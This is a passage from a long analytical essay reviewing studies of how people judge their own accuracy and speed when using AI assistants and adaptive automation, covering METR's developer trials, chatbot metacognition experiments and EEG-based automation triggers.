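That may be true, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. As in the Dunning-Kruger studies, a low score alone can put someone in the overconfident group, even if they rate themselves no higher than other participants rate themselves. Of the 63 participants with the lowest scores, 46 overrated themselves, compared with 7 of the 63 with the highest.

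The scores also came after the advice. Someone who ignored an AI that was usually right would score lower, and unless they lowered their estimate of their own score to match, they would count as overconfident. In that case, refusing the advice would have caused the overconfidence. To find out which came first, the researchers would have needed to ask people to estimate their unaided accuracy before the AI gave any advice.

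The last row of the table also fits poorly with the idea that overconfident people are simply stubborn. When the AI was wrong, the overconfident group was no better at keeping their own right answers than people who judged themselves correctly, though trusting themselves too much should have helped them do so. These figures are rough because the AI was wrong on only two questions in the batch, but they seem to fit people who found the questions hard better than people who were too proud to listen.

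He and colleagues also tried to change people's self-judgements by giving about half of the participants a four-question tutorial between the two batches. It showed them the right answers and explained their mistakes. Among people who had misjudged themselves in the first batch, the average error in self-judgement fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. Those who had overrated themselves then improved slightly, from 46% right to 51%, which could be chance. Those who had underrated themselves fell from 73% to 55%.

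The researchers suggest that the tutorial harmed this last group by making them too confident or by putting them off the AI after showing them its mistakes. But the group switched to the AI's answer about as often as before (48% of disagreements, up from 47%). A simpler explanation for much of the fall is that they were lucky on the first six questions and would have done worse on the next six even without a tutorial. The improvement in self-judgement has a similar problem, because the analysis left out everyone whose first estimate was exactly right. When He and colleagues compared everyone who had the tutorial with everyone who didn't, they found no difference in second-batch results that met their standard for significance.

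### Keeping an aid that slows the work down

The best-known case of people failing to stop using an aid comes from software development in early 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. The 16 participants were experienced programmers who contribute to large open-source projects. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour. They listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then decided at random, with even odds, whether they could use AI on each task.

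They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Each task took about two hours on average. When they could use AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

| Effect of allowing AI on the time a task took | |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast beforehand | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Forecast by economics experts | 39% less |
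| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The developers expected a task that would have taken 100 minutes by hand to take 76 minutes with AI, but it took about 119. If they knew it took 119 minutes and believed AI had cut the time by 20%, they must have thought the task would have taken almost 150 minutes by hand. People who use an aid don't see how long the same task would have taken without it.

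This was a failure to stop because, on the tasks where METR allowed AI, developers could use as much or as little as they found helpful, including none. Becker and colleagues point out that if developers aimed to work as fast as possible and could see the AI slowing them down, they would stop using it, so allowing it could never slow them down much. In the screen recordings that the researchers labelled, developers went without prompting an AI model in only about a sixth of the tasks where AI was allowed. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the changes and doing it by hand.

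The developers missed the slowdown, but none of them could have detected a change of that size from their own tasks. Each did about 15, eight or nine with AI and about seven without. No task came up twice, and some took minutes while others took hours. METR needed all 246 tasks to measure the effect, and even then its 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% slower. The developers' own experience could not have shown them a benefit either, so they were wrong to be so sure of one.

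The correlation between predicted and actual time was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without, so the trial's participants had a fair idea of which tasks would take longer. But knowing when to put the AI aside depends on knowing which tasks it helps with. The trial can't show how well they judged that, because they did each task either with AI or without it.

The developers may also have had a good reason to keep using AI. Some said that it made the work less effortful, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. Becker and colleagues think it unlikely that misjudging their speed was the only reason. Knowingly choosing a slower but easier way to work isn't a mistake. But these developers believed that they were faster, so they can't have been weighing the reduced effort against the time they were losing. A useful follow-up would have been to show them the measured slowdown and see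 who still chose the AI.

The slowdown looks fairly solid for this group. Developers reported their own times, but on the tasks with usable recordings, the recording lengths showed almost the same slowdown (25%, against 24% from the reported times). Some developers said that being in the experiment made them overuse AI, and it is unclear how much this affected the result. The developers also knew their projects extremely well and tended to lose more time on the kinds of task they knew best, so a newcomer to the same code might have gained time.

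### What happened when the tools improved

METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools that could carry out whole programming tasks. The experiment included 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR published the results in February (METR, 2026).

| | Change in task time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
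| From August 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both newer intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true savings were probably larger than these figures. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so the keenest AI users tended to stay out of the study. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. Another completed none of the tasks that the coin flip had assigned to manual work. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged others from joining. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

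The 19% slowdown therefore reflects the tools of early 2025 and is not a reason to stop using AI now. It is still good evidence about self-judgement, because developers believed AI made them faster when it made them slower. Developers who believe the same today are more likely to be right, but that is because the tools have improved. Those who now refuse to work without AI also cannot find out directly when they would be better off without it.

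Self-reported gains from AI have become very large. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked about the value of their work instead, the median answer was a 1.4- to 2-fold increase, depending on the wording of the question.

The time an AI saves on a task can differ from the AI's value, because people take on different work when they have one. A researcher might have an AI build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand. This counts as a large time saving, but without AI they might never have built the dashboard. To judge what the aid is worth, they have to imagine both how long their tasks would have taken without it and which tasks they would have chosen. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for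 estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) has the same difficulty. It estimates time savings of 1.5 to 13 times for seven of METR's technical staff in January 2026, but only on tasks they did with an AI coding tool, and its author regards the figures as a soft upper limit on the real gain.

There are several signs that survey respondents exaggerated. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could check the public output of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the change. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to complete a long survey about AI. Respondents also recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during the first trial, which found a slowdown. The survey and the trial covered mostly different people doing different work,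 so both results could be right, but the trial is a reason to be wary of what respondents recalled.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. METR weakly favors the explanation that the staff knew about the earlier trial and corrected their estimates for it. They may also have corrected too much, or AI may help less with their work.

### Asking an AI what 27 plus 56 is

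Programmers find it hard to work out how much time an AI saves them, even afterwards. With very small tasks, it should be obvious. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied 24 such tasks with 2,691 participants in the United States. Half the tasks were easy and half were more difficult, but all took less than five minutes by hand. The easy ones included adding 27 and 56 and naming the colour made by mixing black and white.

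The researchers asked one group to predict how long the tasks would take. They randomly assigned people in a second group to do the tasks either alone or with a GPT-4o chatbot built into the page.

| Average time per task | Alone | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 99.0 s | 43.3 s | 55.7 s |
| Actual | 93.7 s | 86.2 s | 7.5 s |

People predicted their unaided times well, but using the AI took twice as long as they expected. They seem to have forgotten the work of using it. Writing the prompt took 49 seconds on average, and waiting for the answer and reading it took up most of the remaining time. In terms of the rule for delegation, they knew *p* but underestimated *c*. They expected much less from help in general, since they thought a highly intelligent fellow participant would save them only about 11 seconds.

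On the easy tasks, the AI made people 10 seconds slower. If easy and difficult tasks were about equally common, it must have saved roughly 25 seconds on the difficult ones, so people would have been right to use it only for those. But in a separate study where participants could choose, they used the AI on 38% of the easy tasks, although a comparable group had predicted that they would want it for only 20%. Across all tasks, participants used it on 47%, compared with a predicted 33%.

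Some of this use was harmless curiosity, and some people only checked an answer they already had. The AI also made tasks feel easier. People assigned to use it rated their mental effort at 1.74 out of 7, compared with 2.36 for those working alone. They had expected a bigger difference, but for a task like writing a thank-you note, the saved effort may be worth 10 seconds. Yu and colleagues did not pay people for speed, and nothing important was at stake. They also made everyone in the AI group enter at least one prompt, even for questions a person could answer at a glance, which would have made the AI look slower than it is for someone who uses it sensibly.

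Practice with an aid may not teach people when it isn't worth using. In a third study, with 592 participants, some people first did two tasks with AI, others did two alone, and a control group filled in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use the AI. Those who had just used it chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. They were also less likely to agree that working alone was faster, even though it was on these tasks.

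This looks like what Gao and Lee's model describes, where people who keep using an aid lose track of how well they would do without it. It could also be habit, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, because people had just spent several minutes typing into the same chat box. People who did the first tasks by hand used the AI about as often as the control group, so a few minutes of unaided work didn't lead them to use it less. The study lasted one session, so it doesn't show how months of daily use would affect the choice.

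### Tired drivers who can switch on the automation

All these people were comparing an aid with their own more or less steady performance, whereas a tired driver's performance is getting worse. Letting drivers choose when to use automation might help them cope with fatigue, since they could rest when they needed to and take over again when they felt better.

*Fatigue and Voluntary Utilization of Automation in Simulated Driving* (Neubauer, Matthews and colleagues, 2012) tested this idea on a monotonous 35-minute simulated drive. One group could switch on full automation whenever they liked, and the other had none. For the last five minutes nobody had automation, and the drivers had to react to an emergency.

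Drivers who were already tired before setting off were more likely to use the automation, so in this respect people sought help when they needed it. But the group with automation available ended the drive no less fatigued or stressed than the group without it. Using it was associated with more distress, especially among people prone to fatigue, though this may partly reflect which drivers chose to use it. In the emergency, drivers who had been free to use automation were slower to start steering. This is better evidence than the distress because it compares the two groups as a whole.

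Earlier work had found that automation makes drivers less alert when they are forced to use it, and Neubauer and colleagues concluded that giving drivers the choice did not prevent this. So *p* can fall while the aid is running, which matters when a driver is deciding whether to take back control. Drivers may correctly remember how well they steered half an hour ago, before they handed over, and still overestimate how well they will steer now.

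## Does using an AI assistant change how well people judge themselves?

People who have solved a set of problems with a chatbot can't tell from the finished answers how well they would have done alone. Similarly, a driver who takes back the wheel after half an hour of automation has to guess how well they will steer. The rule for delegation requires people to estimate how well they would do alone, since *p* is the person's own accuracy, but most experiments with AI assistants have asked them how well the task went. If people overestimate that, they may be overrating themselves, the AI or both.

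### Scoring 13 and guessing 17

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people solved 20 logical reasoning problems from the US Law School Admission Test. Each problem appeared beside a ChatGPT window running GPT-4o, and participants had to send it at least one prompt before answering. They rated their confidence in each answer and, at the end, estimated how many of the 20 they had got right using the AI.

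This first study had no unaided group, so the researchers compared the scores with those of the 3,543 people who had taken the same test without AI for Jansen and colleagues. For a second study, they recruited 500 people, half of whom worked without AI. They promised a £0.50 bonus to those whose estimate came close to their real score, but paid it to everyone.

| | Actual score (of 20) | Estimated score | Overestimate |
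|---|---|---|---|
| First study, with AI | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Second study, with AI | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Second study, without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

Jansen and colleagues' participants had averaged 9.5, so in both studies the AI seems to have added about three and a half points. In the second study, the AI raised people's scores by 3.6 points and their estimates by 3.5, so they overestimated themselves by about as much with AI as without it. *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025), a news report on the research, nevertheless describes the AI as distorting people's ability to assess their performance.

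Whether the AI made people more biased depends on the comparison group. In a statistical model that Fernandes and colleagues fitted to the scores, AI users in the first study were about twice as biased as Jansen and colleagues' participants. In the second study, bias was slightly lower with AI than without, but the difference could be due to chance. The second comparison is fairer because both groups took part in the same study and could earn the same bonus. It is still imperfect because the researchers dropped 43 of the 250 unaided participants but only 5 of the 250 with AI, mostly for finishing too fast.

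Sensitivity did not change either. The AUC of the confidence ratings was 0.62 with AI and 0.61 without, so both groups were only a little better than chance at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. People with AI were more confident about all their answers, by eight or nine points out of 100.

ChatGPT scored 13.65 on average when the researchers ran it on the problems by itself, slightly better than the people using it. In the first study, 59% of participants described relying on it heavily, often by pasting in the question and taking the answer. Participants guessed that the AI alone would score 16.5 on average before the test and 17.7 afterwards, when their guess was about four points too high. They guessed that they would score 11.6 without AI, both before and after the test.

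So using ChatGPT for about 40 minutes raised these people's opinion of it but not of themselves. Much of their apparent overconfidence in their own work may be overconfidence in the AI that did most of it.

That distinction matters when people decide whether to delegate. These participants put their own unaided score (*p*) at 11.6 and the AI's (*a*) at 17.7, when the true averages were probably about 9.5 and 13.65. Both guesses are too high, but they are in the right order, so most people who followed them would have been right to use the AI. The exceptions are people who reason well. In the second study, 30 of the 207 unaided participants scored higher than ChatGPT's average. Someone who would get 15 right alone, but thinks the AI gets nearly 18, will let it take the test and lose a point or more. Overrating the AI also gives everyone less reason to check its answers, since a person who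 expects two mistakes will check less carefully than one who expects six.

### Did the Dunning-Kruger pattern disappear?

In both studies, the lowest scorers overestimated their scores more than the highest scorers did. These results don't support Fernandes and colleagues' conclusion that using AI removed the Dunning-Kruger effect, or Dolan's account that low and high performers inflated their scores by similar amounts. In the first study, the lowest-scoring group averaged 10.8 and guessed 15.3, 4.5 points too high, while the highest-scoring group scored 16 and guessed 17.7, 1.7 points too high. In the second study, the difference in overestimation between the lowest and highest scorers was about half as large with AI (0.73 standard deviations) as without it (1.42).

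The claim that the effect vanished rests on the model, in which a person of skill θ gets a share Φ(θ) of the problems right and guesses

estimated share = Φ((θ + *b*) / σ)

*b* is the group's bias, and Φ again turns a position on the bell curve into a share. A σ above 1 squeezes people's guesses together, so weak performers overestimate themselves more, which Fernandes and colleagues count as the Dunning-Kruger effect. Without AI, σ was 1.78 in Jansen and colleagues' data and 1.53 in the second study. With AI, it was 1.01 and 1.13, and neither figure could be distinguished from 1.

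Even with σ at exactly 1, the model predicts that weaker people overestimate their scores by more problems, because there is less room to overestimate near the top of the test. With the first study's bias of 0.45, someone who gets 10 of the 20 problems right guesses 13.5, and someone who gets 16 right guesses 18. So the model and the table of scores can both be correct, but saying that everyone overestimated equally will mislead readers.

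The pattern may have flattened because the scores were so similar. When everybody takes answers from the same source, their results bunch together. In the first study, 114 of the 246 participants scored either 14 or 15 and nobody scored above 16, which was lower than the average guess. With smaller differences in performance, there is less for people to misjudge. Fernandes and colleagues accept that the AI may have left people equally skilled and equally unaware. That would not mean it had corrected a special deficit in the unskilled, who may never have had one.

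People who claimed a better technical understanding of AI also overestimated their scores slightly more, with correlations of about 0.2 in both studies. But participants rated their own understanding, and people who overrate their understanding may well overrate their scores too, so this result doesn't show that teaching people about AI makes them worse judges of their own performance.

### When the AI is nearly always wrong

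People who used ChatGPT misjudged their scores but did better than they would have alone. Marcoccia and colleagues removed that benefit by pairing an AI model with questions it almost always got wrong. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that people seldom write about online. Participants could always decline to answer.

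In one of the first two experiments, the share of "I don't know" responses was 44% among people without AI and 3% among those who could consult it. In the other, the shares were 36% and 6%. Across the groups with no money at stake, accuracy was 27.5% without AI and 9.2% with it. The advice must therefore have replaced some answers that people would have got right by themselves, as well as leading them to give wrong answers where they would have said "I don't know".

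Only one experiment measured confidence. Without AI, participants' confidence averaged 29.6 out of 100 and they got 28% of the questions right, which is almost no bias if the ratings are read as probabilities. With AI, their confidence averaged 75.9 and they got 10% right, a bias of 66 points, far larger than any bias in the law-school problems. When money was at stake, confidence still roughly doubled with AI, from 37.7 to 73.5.

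In three of the experiments, half the participants earned ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. Under these terms, a person should answer only if they are more likely to be right than wrong.

| | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, confidence ratings, no stakes | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
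| The same, with stakes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Advice on request, no stakes | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| The same, with reminders of the stakes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Advice always shown, no stakes | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| The same, with reminders of the stakes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With money at stake, people relied on the AI less but still rarely said that they didn't know. In the experiment with reminders and advice on request, the average participant playing for money lost about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it. Those with AI lost more because they answered nearly everything and got most of it wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline to answer, but found no sign of this in any of the three experiments. Money had a small effect with or without the AI.

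An operator who can't identify an aircraft may need to say so, for example to get a second opinion. These results suggest that few operators will do this if the console already shows the aid's label, whether or not they asked for it. Participants who were automatically shown the advice behaved much like those who requested it.

However, the design cannot show the effect of good advice. The AI was nearly always wrong, so anyone who followed it was bound to become less accurate. If it had been right 90% of the time, it would have made sense for people to stop saying "I don't know", and a confidence of 76 would have been too low. Marcoccia and colleagues tried the questions on newer models, which often answered most of them correctly, so participants used to such models had reason to expect a correct answer. Their mistake was again largely about *a*, because they could only have known how bad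 this AI was at film trivia from what they remembered of the films.

The study also didn't give any group the same wrong answers from a person or a website, so people might have stopped saying "I don't know" with any source that sounded confident.

### Confidence that stays after the AI has gone

Neither experiment clearly shows people changing their minds about their own ability. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for this more directly in *As Confidence Aligns*. They gave 270 people in the United States eight facts about each of a series of strangers, such as age, occupation and years of education, and had them predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants judged 40 cases alone, 40 with an AI and a final 40 alone. In the middle stage, the AI was right on 80% of cases and displayed an average confidence of 80.4%. On every case, participants gave their own answer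 and their confidence in it before they saw the AI's, so they couldn't copy its confidence for that case.

When the AI was introduced, people's average confidence in their own answers moved closer to 80%. After it was removed, their confidence moved only part of the way back. It made no detectable difference whether the AI advised the person, shared the decision with them or decided alone while they watched. Participants who learned after each case whether they had been right shifted less, and by the last stage the gap between their confidence and the AI's was no longer reliably different from the gap at the start.

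Without help, participants were right on only 64% of cases. In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 were already overconfident but less confident than the AI, so any further move towards its confidence made them more overconfident. Participants who had the AI as an adviser reported confidence that was on average about 8 points from the AI's, although they were about 16 points less accurate than the AI. If an operator's *p* drifts towards the aid's *a* in this way, the operator will see a smaller difference between the two than there is, and may keep work that they should hand over.

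The evidence would be stronger if some participants had done all three stages without an AI. Most people's confidence started below 80%, and practice alone might have raised it. Li and colleagues reply that some of those who started above 80% came down, but people with unusually high ratings in one stage tend to have less extreme ones in the next. Confidence also moved partly back once the AI was gone, which is better evidence for their view because steady practice wouldn't explain it. An experimenter could settle the matter by giving one group an AI that states 60% confidence and another group one that states 95%, and seeing whether the groups' self-confidence diverges.

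### How an assistant might distort self-judgement

One proposed explanation is that people judge themselves by what they and the AI produce together, so if a report reads well, they conclude that they write well. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research in which searching the internet led people to overrate how well they could explain things, as though they had mistaken what was online for their own knowledge. The first law-school study counts against this explanation, at least over a single session, because people's guesses about their unaided scores did not change. Colombatto and colleagues' participants were also no more confident than others when they planned their last event alone.

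Another explanation is that people may mistake the ease of following a chatbot's smooth prose for understanding. Dolan calls this the "illusion of explanatory depth". People who work through a hard problem themselves usually get stuck, which warns them that they may be wrong. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) reports that instant, fluent answers weaken the feeling of difficulty that normally makes people check their work, especially for novices.

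In the most relevant experiment, by Steyvers and colleagues and summarised by Koch, longer explanations made the 301 participants more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is confidence in the AI, though, and people can trust an explanation without thinking they could have produced it. If fluent answers removed the warning signs of a mistake, people using ChatGPT should have been worse than unaided people at spotting their own wrong answers. In the second law-school study they weren't, but the unaided group was so poor at spotting its errors that ChatGPT users had little room to do worse, so the comparison is a weak test.

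Koch adds that explanations can also help. In work by von Zahn and colleagues, people became better at judging themselves and at delegating when explanations showed how the model's reasoning differed from their own. An explanation's effect on self-judgement may therefore depend on whether it gives people something to compare with their own thinking.

Finally, Li and colleagues suggest that people may imitate the AI's confidence, sometimes without meaning to, as members of a group come to express similar levels of confidence when they make decisions together. This would explain why merely watching the AI was enough to change people's confidence, and why it could fall as well as rise. Neither should happen if people based their confidence on the quality of their joint work with the AI. None of these explanations fits METR's developers especially well. They thought AI was saving them time when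 it was slowing them down, so their error was about speed, and no one showed them a confidence level to copy.

### Koch's four variables

Koch tries to fit these findings into one account. The Dunning-Kruger effect involves only how good people are and how good they think they are. Koch argues that AI makes it necessary to track four things: the output people produce, what they understand, how good they think they are, and how well their confidence matches their accuracy. Without an AI, an essay by a novice usually reads like one, so output is a fair guide to understanding. With an AI the two come apart, which Koch calls *AI-mediated metacognitive decoupling*. It has three conditions:

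1. Output improves much more than understanding.
2. People's opinion of themselves rises about as much as their output.
3. The match between confidence and competence gets worse or fails to improve.

Koch offers this as a conceptual proposal, and acknowledges that the direct evidence covers few kinds of task and that most studies address only part of the proposal.

Whether the law-school problems fit the second condition depends on which estimate is used. People's estimates of their score with the AI rose by 3.5 points, almost as much as their actual scores, which rose by 3.6. But if the condition is about how able people think they are, the relevant figure is their guess about working alone, which stayed at 11.6. Koch also describes the gap between performance and self-assessment as widening with AI, whereas in the second study it stayed the same.

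Marcoccia and colleagues' results fit Koch's account only if "output" means the number of answers people give, because participants' accuracy fell while their confidence rose. That reading is reasonable, since a person who doesn't know the film can see that they have an answer but not that it is wrong. But the account is harder to refute if "output" can mean quantity in one experiment and quality in another. Li and colleagues' results don't fit as easily, because participants' self-confidence shifted even when they only watched the AI decide and produced nothing better than before. Koch treats borrowed confidence as one of the causes of decoupling, but it can occur without any change in output.

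None of these experiments tested whether people understood more or less after using the AI, so they can't check the first condition. A field experiment by Bastani and colleagues came closer. As Koch reports, 994 students practised mathematics over a school term, some with a chatbot based on GPT-4 that gave answers freely. Compared with students without AI, those students did 48% better during practice but 17% worse once the chatbot was gone. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, add that the students did not recognise the decline. This is the best support for Koch's account, because the students' output rose while their skill fell behind, and they did not notice.

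In Maier and colleagues' own experiment, 704 participants practised fraction arithmetic, most of them with an AI assistant, and then took a test without it. During practice, some of those with the assistant saw messages about how much help they had asked for and what this meant for their skills. They asked for complete answers less often than those who saw no messages, and did better on the test. This would make sense if people don't notice on their own that the help is reducing how much they learn, but the messages may simply have prompted them to try harder. Both experiments ended with a test that people had to take alone, so neither can show whether misjudging themselves would have led anyone to ask the AI for help at the wrong time.

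## What can a system measure instead of asking?

If operators can't tell when they need help, a designer can have the system take measurements and act on them. Hinss, Brock and Roy (2022), in *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction*, favour this approach for people who work long hours at complex systems. They argue that letting users decide when they need help assumes people can accurately judge their own mental state.

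An adaptive system's *trigger* is the signal or rule that makes it start or stop helping. Bailey and colleagues list five kinds: critical events, measured performance, models of the operator, physiological signals, and hybrids of these. Because no sensor can directly read *p*, the person's own accuracy on the next item, a trigger measures something that usually accompanies a low *p*, such as a crowded screen or a change in brain activity. It fails when that sign appears while *p* is high, or is absent while *p* is low.

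### Events and models

The simplest trigger is an event in the outside world. *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) gives the example of an aircraft that activates all its defences as soon as a "pop-up" weapon delivery begins. The designer decides beforehand which events are likely to overload people, and the software detects them. An air-defence console might take over labelling aircraft when more than ten unidentified ones are on the screen and hand the task back when there are fewer than six. The gap between the two numbers keeps the task from switching back and forth when the count hovers around ten.

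A fixed rule for when automation helps needs no measurement of the operator, who can also learn the rule and anticipate changes. But the rule doesn't respond to events the designer didn't foresee, and it is the same for everyone. If help starts at eleven aircraft, a rested expert gets it despite being able to manage fifteen, while an exhausted novice struggling with eight gets none.

A system can use a model of the operator to predict when people will struggle. *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations* (Montgomery, 2001) describes one way to do this, by observing people doing the task in advance, finding the points where their performance drops, and scheduling help for those points. More elaborate models also include the state of the system, outside events and what the operator is expected to do next. Morris and colleagues' program for the aerial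 search task was a model-based trigger.

A very crude model of the person can also work. In Fügener and colleagues' simulation, the AI handed images to people, and its only information about them was the average accuracy of people working alone. The team still did much better than either the AI or the person alone. If an aid can estimate its own accuracy (*a*) well for each item, the designer may get much of the benefit by assuming an average *p*.

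The assumption fails when the person is far from average. Parasuraman and colleagues point out that a model-based trigger can't respond to differences between people, or to changes in one person from hour to hour. Montgomery adds that scheduled help is less useful when events are unpredictable, such as during start-up or an emergency.

### Measured performance

A system can respond to individuals by scoring them as they work. In Parasuraman and colleagues' main experiment, 16 young adults ran simulated five-minute reconnaissance missions with a drone and a ground robot. They identified targets that the drone found, told the robot what to do when it stopped, and acknowledged radio messages for their own call sign. Eight times per mission, an icon on the map moved, and they pressed a key if they noticed the change.

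After four icon moves, about halfway through the mission, the software checked how many the participant had noticed. If it was fewer than half, an aid took over identifying the drone's targets for the rest of the mission. Otherwise, the participant continued without it. In other missions, the aid came on at the halfway point for everyone, or never came on.

| | No aid | Aid for everyone | Aid only if below 50% |
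|---|---|---|---|
| Icon moves noticed in the second half | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly in the second half | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Rated workload (of 100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

The aid clearly helped. Parasuraman and colleagues also credit the performance trigger with a benefit of its own, since people noticed about a third more icon moves with it than when everyone got the aid. (The difference on the questions could have been chance.)

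However, the trigger hardly ever withheld the aid. In the harder missions, the aid came on for every participant. In the easier ones, it stayed off for three participants the first time and one the second. So in 60 of the 64 missions with the performance trigger, people got the same aid at the same moment as when everyone got it. Better timing therefore can't explain the 15-point gain, and it isn't clear what does. The 50% cut-off was bound to turn the aid on almost every time, because people in an earlier experiment with the same task had noticed between 9% and 44% of the moves, depending on the conditions.

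Parasuraman and colleagues also report that in the easier missions, the aid brought the other 13 participants up to the level of the three who had passed the 50% mark. Some of this would have happened without the aid, because the test had only four icon moves. Someone who notices 30% of moves in the long run has a 35% chance of noticing at least two of the four and getting no help. Someone who notices 60% has an 18% chance of noticing fewer than two and getting help they don't need. The three who passed were probably lucky as well as good, and their luck wouldn't carry over to the second half.

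A longer test would be more reliable, but it would further delay help that already comes late. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) describes performance triggers as reactive, because the person has to start doing badly before the system responds. That is tolerable when the first mistakes are missed icons, but much less so when they are misidentified aircraft.

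Deciding when to stop helping is harder than deciding when to start, both for people and for a system that scores performance. Once the system has taken over a task, the person produces no more results on it to score. The system can score the person's remaining tasks, but a good score there may be due to the help. If so, the score falls when the system withdraws the help, and the help comes back. Montgomery warns that such systems can switch back and forth so rapidly that people lose track of who is doing what.

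Montgomery's first experiment shows how this goes wrong. Seventeen students kept the water in two reservoirs between set levels while resetting gauges and clicking on a bar when it turned red. The computer could take over the gauges. In one version, it did so when the water in a reservoir went outside the set levels. In a more sensitive version, it also did so when the student was slow to click four times in a row or made errors on more than 10% of the gauges.

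In some sessions the computer also decided when to hand the gauges back. On 9.4% of display updates in these sessions, students tried to operate gauges that the computer was already handling. The figure was 6.1% when students took the gauges back themselves, even though the computer then had the gauges for much more of the time. It was 1.4% when students made all the switches.

In a second experiment, Montgomery reduced the errors by having the computer signal when a switch was due and leaving the student to carry it out. Making the computer wait for evidence that performance was still changing after performance crossed the threshold also helped. This improved performance without heavy use of the automation, but results on the secondary tasks were slightly worse.

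### The brain-signal loop

Some jobs give a computer little to score. An operator watching a quiet screen may press nothing for ten minutes, whether alert or half asleep. Bailey and colleagues note that physiological signals don't have this problem, because sensors can record them continuously. Researchers have tried heart rate and pupil size, but the best-known system uses an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. Pope, Bogart and Bartolome developed it in 1995. In Bailey and colleagues' version, it controlled a task in which people used a joystick to keep a moving circle on a set of cross hairs:

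1. Four electrodes, at positions called Cz, Pz, P3 and P4 on the top and towards the back of the head, pick up small voltages. The computer samples each one 200 times a second.
2. The computer processes the signal in blocks of 512 samples, or 2.56 seconds, and discards blocks with abnormally high voltages, which can come from movement rather than the brain.
3. A Fourier transform splits each block into its frequencies. The computer adds up the power in three bands: theta (4 to 8 cycles per second), alpha (8 to 13) and beta (13 to 22).
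4. From these it calculates the *engagement index*, 20 × beta / (alpha + theta). Higher values are supposed to mean that the person is more engaged, and the index normally lies between 2 and 20.
5. The computer calculates the index over the last 20 seconds and updates it every 2 seconds.
6. It compares the result with the person's own baseline, which is their average index over a 20-minute practice session, and switches the task between manual and automatic when the index departs from it.

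Suppose beta makes up 18% of the signal's power, alpha 32% and theta 40%. The index is 20 × 18 / (32 + 40), or 5. If beta rises to 24% while alpha and theta together fall to 60%, the index rises to 8.

The loop is meant to keep engagement moderate, so it has to counteract the changes it measures, like a thermostat. When the index rises above the baseline, the system should automate the task, leaving the person less to do. When the index falls below the baseline, the system should give the task back, which ought to wake the person up a little. A drowsy operator therefore gets more work, although a designer worried about mistakes might want to give them less.

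The 20-second window delays the response. If the baseline is 6 and the index jumps from 5 to 8, the average takes nearly seven seconds to pass 6, because about a third of the window has to fill with new data. The computer then acts at the next update, at eight seconds. A shorter window would reduce the delay but make the computer respond to more random fluctuation.

A more basic problem is that the baseline is the person's own average. On an ordinary day, the index is above it roughly half the time, so the automation keeps switching on even if the person is coping well. In Bailey and colleagues' experiment, each stretch of automation lasted ten seconds on average. Earlier experiments had found that people tracked better with the loop, but participants in this one did no better than yoked partners, who got the same switches at the same times regardless of their own brain activity.

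### A test with air traffic controllers

Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, tested a different brain signal, one that tracks workload rather than engagement, on more realistic work. As a task gets harder, theta power at the front of the head tends to rise and alpha power further back tends to fall. The 12 participants were student air traffic controllers in Toulouse, nearing the end of three years' training.

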